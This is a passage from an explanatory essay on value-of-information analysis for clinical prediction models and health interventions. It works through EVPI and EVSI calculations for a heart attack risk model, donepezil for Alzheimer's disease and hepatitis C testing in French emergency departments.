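5. Work out the average net benefit of each policy, and subtract the highest of these three averages from the result of step 4.

In symbols, with E for the average over all the resamples,

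EVPI = E[max(0, NB of model, NB of treating everyone)] − max(0, E[NB of model], E[NB of treating everyone])

The table shows the first three resamples and the overall averages, in true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Resample | Use the model | Treat everyone | Gain from knowing the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 101.0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 0 |
| Average of 10,000 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 0.5 |

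The model was best in 75.9% of the resamples, and treating everyone was best in the rest. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.5 true positives per 1,000 patients, a quarter of the model's expected gain. Americans have about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the expected loss nationwide is 400 true positives a year, or the equivalent in 19,600 unnecessary treatments. A true positive here is a patient correctly selected for aggressive treatment, and the treatment won't save all 400. Sadatsafavi and colleagues think further validation is justified, since such studies often reuse existing data and cost fairly little. When the analysis used all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at this threshold fell to zero.

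To calculate EVSI, Sadatsafavi and colleagues add an imaginary future study to each scenario:

1. Draw a possible true prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, given what the 500 patients showed.
2. Simulate a new study of N patients for whom those values are true.
3. Pool the simulated data with the existing data, and choose the policy that looks best.
4. Record the true net benefit of that policy in this scenario, which may be lower than it looked.
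5. Repeat many times, average the results, and subtract the net benefit of the policy that is best on current evidence.

At the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 patients had an EVSI of 1.01 true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with a maximum of 1.25 (the EVPI). An EVSI of 1.01 is equivalent to about 800 true positives a year across the United States. Increasing the study size beyond 4,000 patients added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero because the model was so clearly the best policy that no plausible result would have changed the choice.

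A study designed this way can be smaller than one designed by the usual rules, which require narrow confidence intervals for each measure of performance. In a 2025 paper, Sadatsafavi and colleagues planned a hypothetical London study of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate. The study needed 1,181 patients to be 90% sure of narrow enough intervals for every measure, or 522 if one measure of calibration was left out. With just 306 patients, it had a 90% chance of identifying the policy with the highest net benefit at a 20% threshold. Sadatsafavi and colleagues put the expected gain in net benefit from increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 at only 8.8%, and recommended 522.

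That calculation assumes that people will follow common practice by judging the model on the new study alone and ignoring what they knew before. Sadatsafavi and colleagues question this practice, and the two-scenario example shows how it can do harm. If a panel always followed a study that was right only 70% of the time, the average gain would be 1.8 true positives per 1,000 patients, less than the 2.0 it would have been without the study.

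### Validate the model or improve it?

Validation can show whether an existing model is worth using, but a better model might be more useful. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) define a separate EVPI for the development stage. It compares a model with an ideal version that uses the same patient characteristics but gives each its correct weight. They built a model from 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, and at a 2% threshold it gained 0.6 true positives per 1,000 over treating everyone. The ideal version would have gained 1.1, so a larger development sample could have nearly doubled the model's advantage. The calculation assumes that the model has the right form, so they advise caution when applying it to machine-learning models, which have many adjustable parameters.

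Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, measure how much of the uncertainty comes from model development and how much from validation. They built a model with 1,231 patients from one region of the trial and validated it with 1,717 from another. At a 2% threshold, 58% of the variance in the model's estimated gain came from the limited development sample, and even an infinitely large validation study would not have reduced that part. At a 10% threshold the share was 26%, so a larger validation study would have been more useful there.

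### When the confidence interval includes zero

The confidence interval comparing the first heart attack model with treating everyone includes zero, so it doesn't establish which policy is better. Many people would reject the model for this reason, but doctors still have to follow one policy or the other. Treating everyone until the model is proven better would lose an expected 1,600 true positives a year across the United States, four times the expected loss from using the model despite the uncertainty.

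In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) make this argument about donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main trial lasted only 24 weeks, so they simulated the disease over 210 weeks. Valuing a QALY at $50,000, they estimated an average net gain of $1,220 per patient, with a standard deviation of $2,168. There was a 68% chance that the drug was worth its cost, well below the 95% or 97.5% usually required. If the health system refused the drug for that reason, it would give up an expected $1,064 million, or about 21,000 QALYs, across current and future American patients.

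When the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, EVPI has a simple formula:

EVPI per patient = σ × [φ(D) − D × (1 − Φ(D))]

Here σ is the standard deviation, D is the average gain divided by σ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For donepezil, D is 0.56 and the term in square brackets is 0.179, so the EVPI is about $388 per patient, or $339 million for an estimated 872,000 patients. On these figures, the health system should have paid for the drug while considering funding more research.

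Claxton and colleagues also calculated that perfect information about how long the drug keeps working was worth $270 million, compared with $84 million for information about its effect within the first 24 weeks and $36 million for information about patients' quality of life. A longer trial was therefore more promising than repeating the first trial with more patients. Michaud and Kuntz (2015) applied the approach in *Value of Information Analysis to Explore the Uncertainty* to a spinal-fluid test for choosing which people with mild memory and thinking problems to treat.

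The argument for ignoring the confidence interval has limits. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can treat adoption and further research as separate decisions only if they are neutral about risk and can reverse the adoption without loss. In practice, hospitals have to install software and train staff, and a guideline panel that keeps changing its advice loses credibility.

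The two-scenario example shows when these costs justify waiting. Suppose that a one-year study would establish whether the model helps or harms patients in the service with 10,000 patients a year. Adopting the model now would gain an average of 20 true positives during that year. But there is a 25% chance that the study will show the model to be harmful, in which case the set-up cost would be wasted. Waiting is therefore better only if the set-up costs more than the equivalent of 80 true positives. Changing a line in a guideline might cost much less than that, while rebuilding a hospital's record system could cost more.

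Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2026) write that an interval including zero warrants further research whether or not hospitals adopt the model. This claim is too general, because the research may cost more than it is worth, as it did for the small hospital.

A rule against adopting any model without a new study can also make the study look more valuable than it is. Under such a rule, the panel in the example would treat everyone until the study was finished, and the 90% study would appear to gain 2.6 true positives per 1,000 patients instead of 0.6. The other 2.0 true positives come from lifting the rule, which the panel could do without a study. As Claxton and colleagues argue, the choice should not depend on which option is current practice, because that is a historical accident.

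### Testing for hepatitis C in French emergency departments

A similar analysis can help a health service decide whether to introduce a test that nobody has tried locally. In *Early cost-utility analysis of hepatitis C virus testing for emergency department attendees*, Noiriel and Williams (2023) modelled testing in French emergency departments for hepatitis C, a virus that slowly damages the liver. Staff would test patients who were already having blood taken, unless they refused. No recent French study had measured how common the infection is among emergency patients, so Noiriel and Williams multiplied the rate in the general population, 0.3%, by 3.8, the average ratio between the two groups' rates in other European studies.

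| Per 100,000 people attending | Number |
|---|---|
| Infected without knowing it | about 220 |
| Of these, have blood taken (40%) | 88 |
| Of these, accept the test (79%) | 70 |
| Of these, enter care (33%) | 23 |

In the model, the 47 people who are diagnosed but don't enter care do no better than they would have without testing. Even so, testing prevents about five deaths per 100,000 attendees and costs €3,813 per QALY, well below both limits Noiriel and Williams considered (€18,592 and €33,817). Testing was worth its cost in 70% of simulations at the lower limit and 82% at the higher one.

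Over two years, the EVPI was €17 million at the lower limit and €10 million at the higher one. It falls as the limit rises because testing becomes more clearly worthwhile, so a wrong decision is less likely. Both figures are probably too high, since hepatitis C is becoming rarer in France and some people attend more than once a year. Noiriel and Williams did not calculate EVSI, so their results give a maximum value for further research but not the value of any particular study.

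They suggest surveys of how common the infection is and pilot studies of how many patients enter care. These two facts might not be equally useful for deciding whether to test. When Noiriel and Williams varied the share of patients entering care between 20% and 60% and kept everything else the same, testing was always worth its cost. Measuring this share alone might therefore not change the decision, although a programme that raised it could help many patients.

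### Trials, modelling or a calculation

People disagree about how much evidence a test or model needs before hospitals adopt it. Some want a randomised trial with patient outcomes. The best argument for requiring one is that accurate predictions have failed to help in some trials. Even a large validation study could not have shown that doctors would hardly ever act on RISKINDEX, or that patients in LungIMPACT would wait just as long for a scan. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a report in which researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions call for AI to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, though they don't insist on a trial before every adoption. The report cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, only 5% of which used real patient data.

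But trials are slow and, as with the Kenyan clinic assistant, may need more than 100,000 patients to detect a small benefit. Handler acknowledges that newer models have already replaced many of those in the studies the report covers. If a hospital waits for a trial, the model may no longer be sold by the time the results arrive, and its patients will have gone without a tool that would probably have helped them.

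Others accept decision modelling when good evidence about the treatment already exists, as Phelps and Mushlin did with their two hurdles. The case for modelling is strong in hepatitis C, where drugs cure over 90% of the patients who take them. A trial of hepatitis C testing would mostly measure that effect again, and it would have to follow a huge number of people for decades to detect five fewer deaths per 100,000.

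In 2019 France's health technology authority, the HAS, rejected hepatitis C screening for the whole population, even though modelling had found it cost-effective. The HAS said that robust evidence was lacking, and it doubted that universal testing was feasible, given France's experience with HIV screening. Its concern was reasonable, because a drug trial can't show how many people will accept a test or come back for treatment. A pilot study could measure both without following anyone for decades.

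Claxton and colleagues argue that the right amount of evidence depends on what we already know, how many patients the decision affects and how much further research would cost, so they reject any fixed standard. EVSI combines all three factors, so it can justify a large trial of one model and no further research on another. A fixed standard would require the same study whether the decision affected 5,000 patients or 50,000, although the study in the earlier example was worth its cost only for the larger group.

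### What the calculation assumes

EVSI's main weakness is that it depends on assumptions about what is uncertain and by how much. The two EVPI estimates for the heart attack model show how much these assumptions can matter. The 2022 paper gives 0.5 true positives per 1,000 patients and the 2024 paper gives 1.25, apparently from the same 500 patients. The earlier calculation used only the data, while the later one started from a flat prior, which treats every possible sensitivity as equally likely before the data are considered. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary deaths, one that the model caught and one that it missed.

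The model had missed only two real deaths, so one more makes a large difference. According to the published counts, its expected advantage over treating everyone falls from 2 true positives per 1,000 patients to about 0.2. With the two options nearly tied, a wrong choice is more likely and further information is more valuable. The discrepancy may not matter for a cheap study of existing records, because even the lower estimate amounts to 400 true positives a year, but it could determine whether an expensive trial is worthwhile.

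In the Alzheimer's analysis, the length of the simulation mattered even more. Over 24 weeks, donepezil was not worth its cost even at $100,000 per QALY, and perfect information was worth at most $4.6 million, compared with $339 million in the longer simulation. The longer simulation relied on 13 clinical experts' guesses about how long the drug keeps working. Claxton and colleagues cautiously treated these guesses as a single opinion, with a standard deviation of 47 weeks. Treating them as 13 independent measurements would have reduced the standard deviation to about 13 weeks and made further research look less valuable.

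They reply that nobody can avoid such guesses. Anyone who considers only the 24 weeks of the trial is in effect assuming that the drug stops working on the last day. That assumption is no better supported, and many experts would find it hard to believe. When a guess is explicit, other people can at least challenge it and repeat the calculation with their own.

A harder problem is that the heart attack calculations cover only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients. The EVPI fell to zero with the full American data, so more data of the same kind would not change the decision, but doctors might still not use the model.

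Suppose the health service in the earlier example knows that the model would gain 100 true positives over five years if doctors used it, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they will ignore it and treat everyone. Setting it up costs the equivalent of 40 true positives, so adopting it gains 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 on average. If the service could find out beforehand whether doctors would use the model, it would pay for the set-up only when they would, and gain 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 on average. The information is therefore worth 20 true positives, but its calculated value would be zero if we assumed that doctors always follow the model. The service could get this information from a trial in a few hospitals, but not from another validation study.
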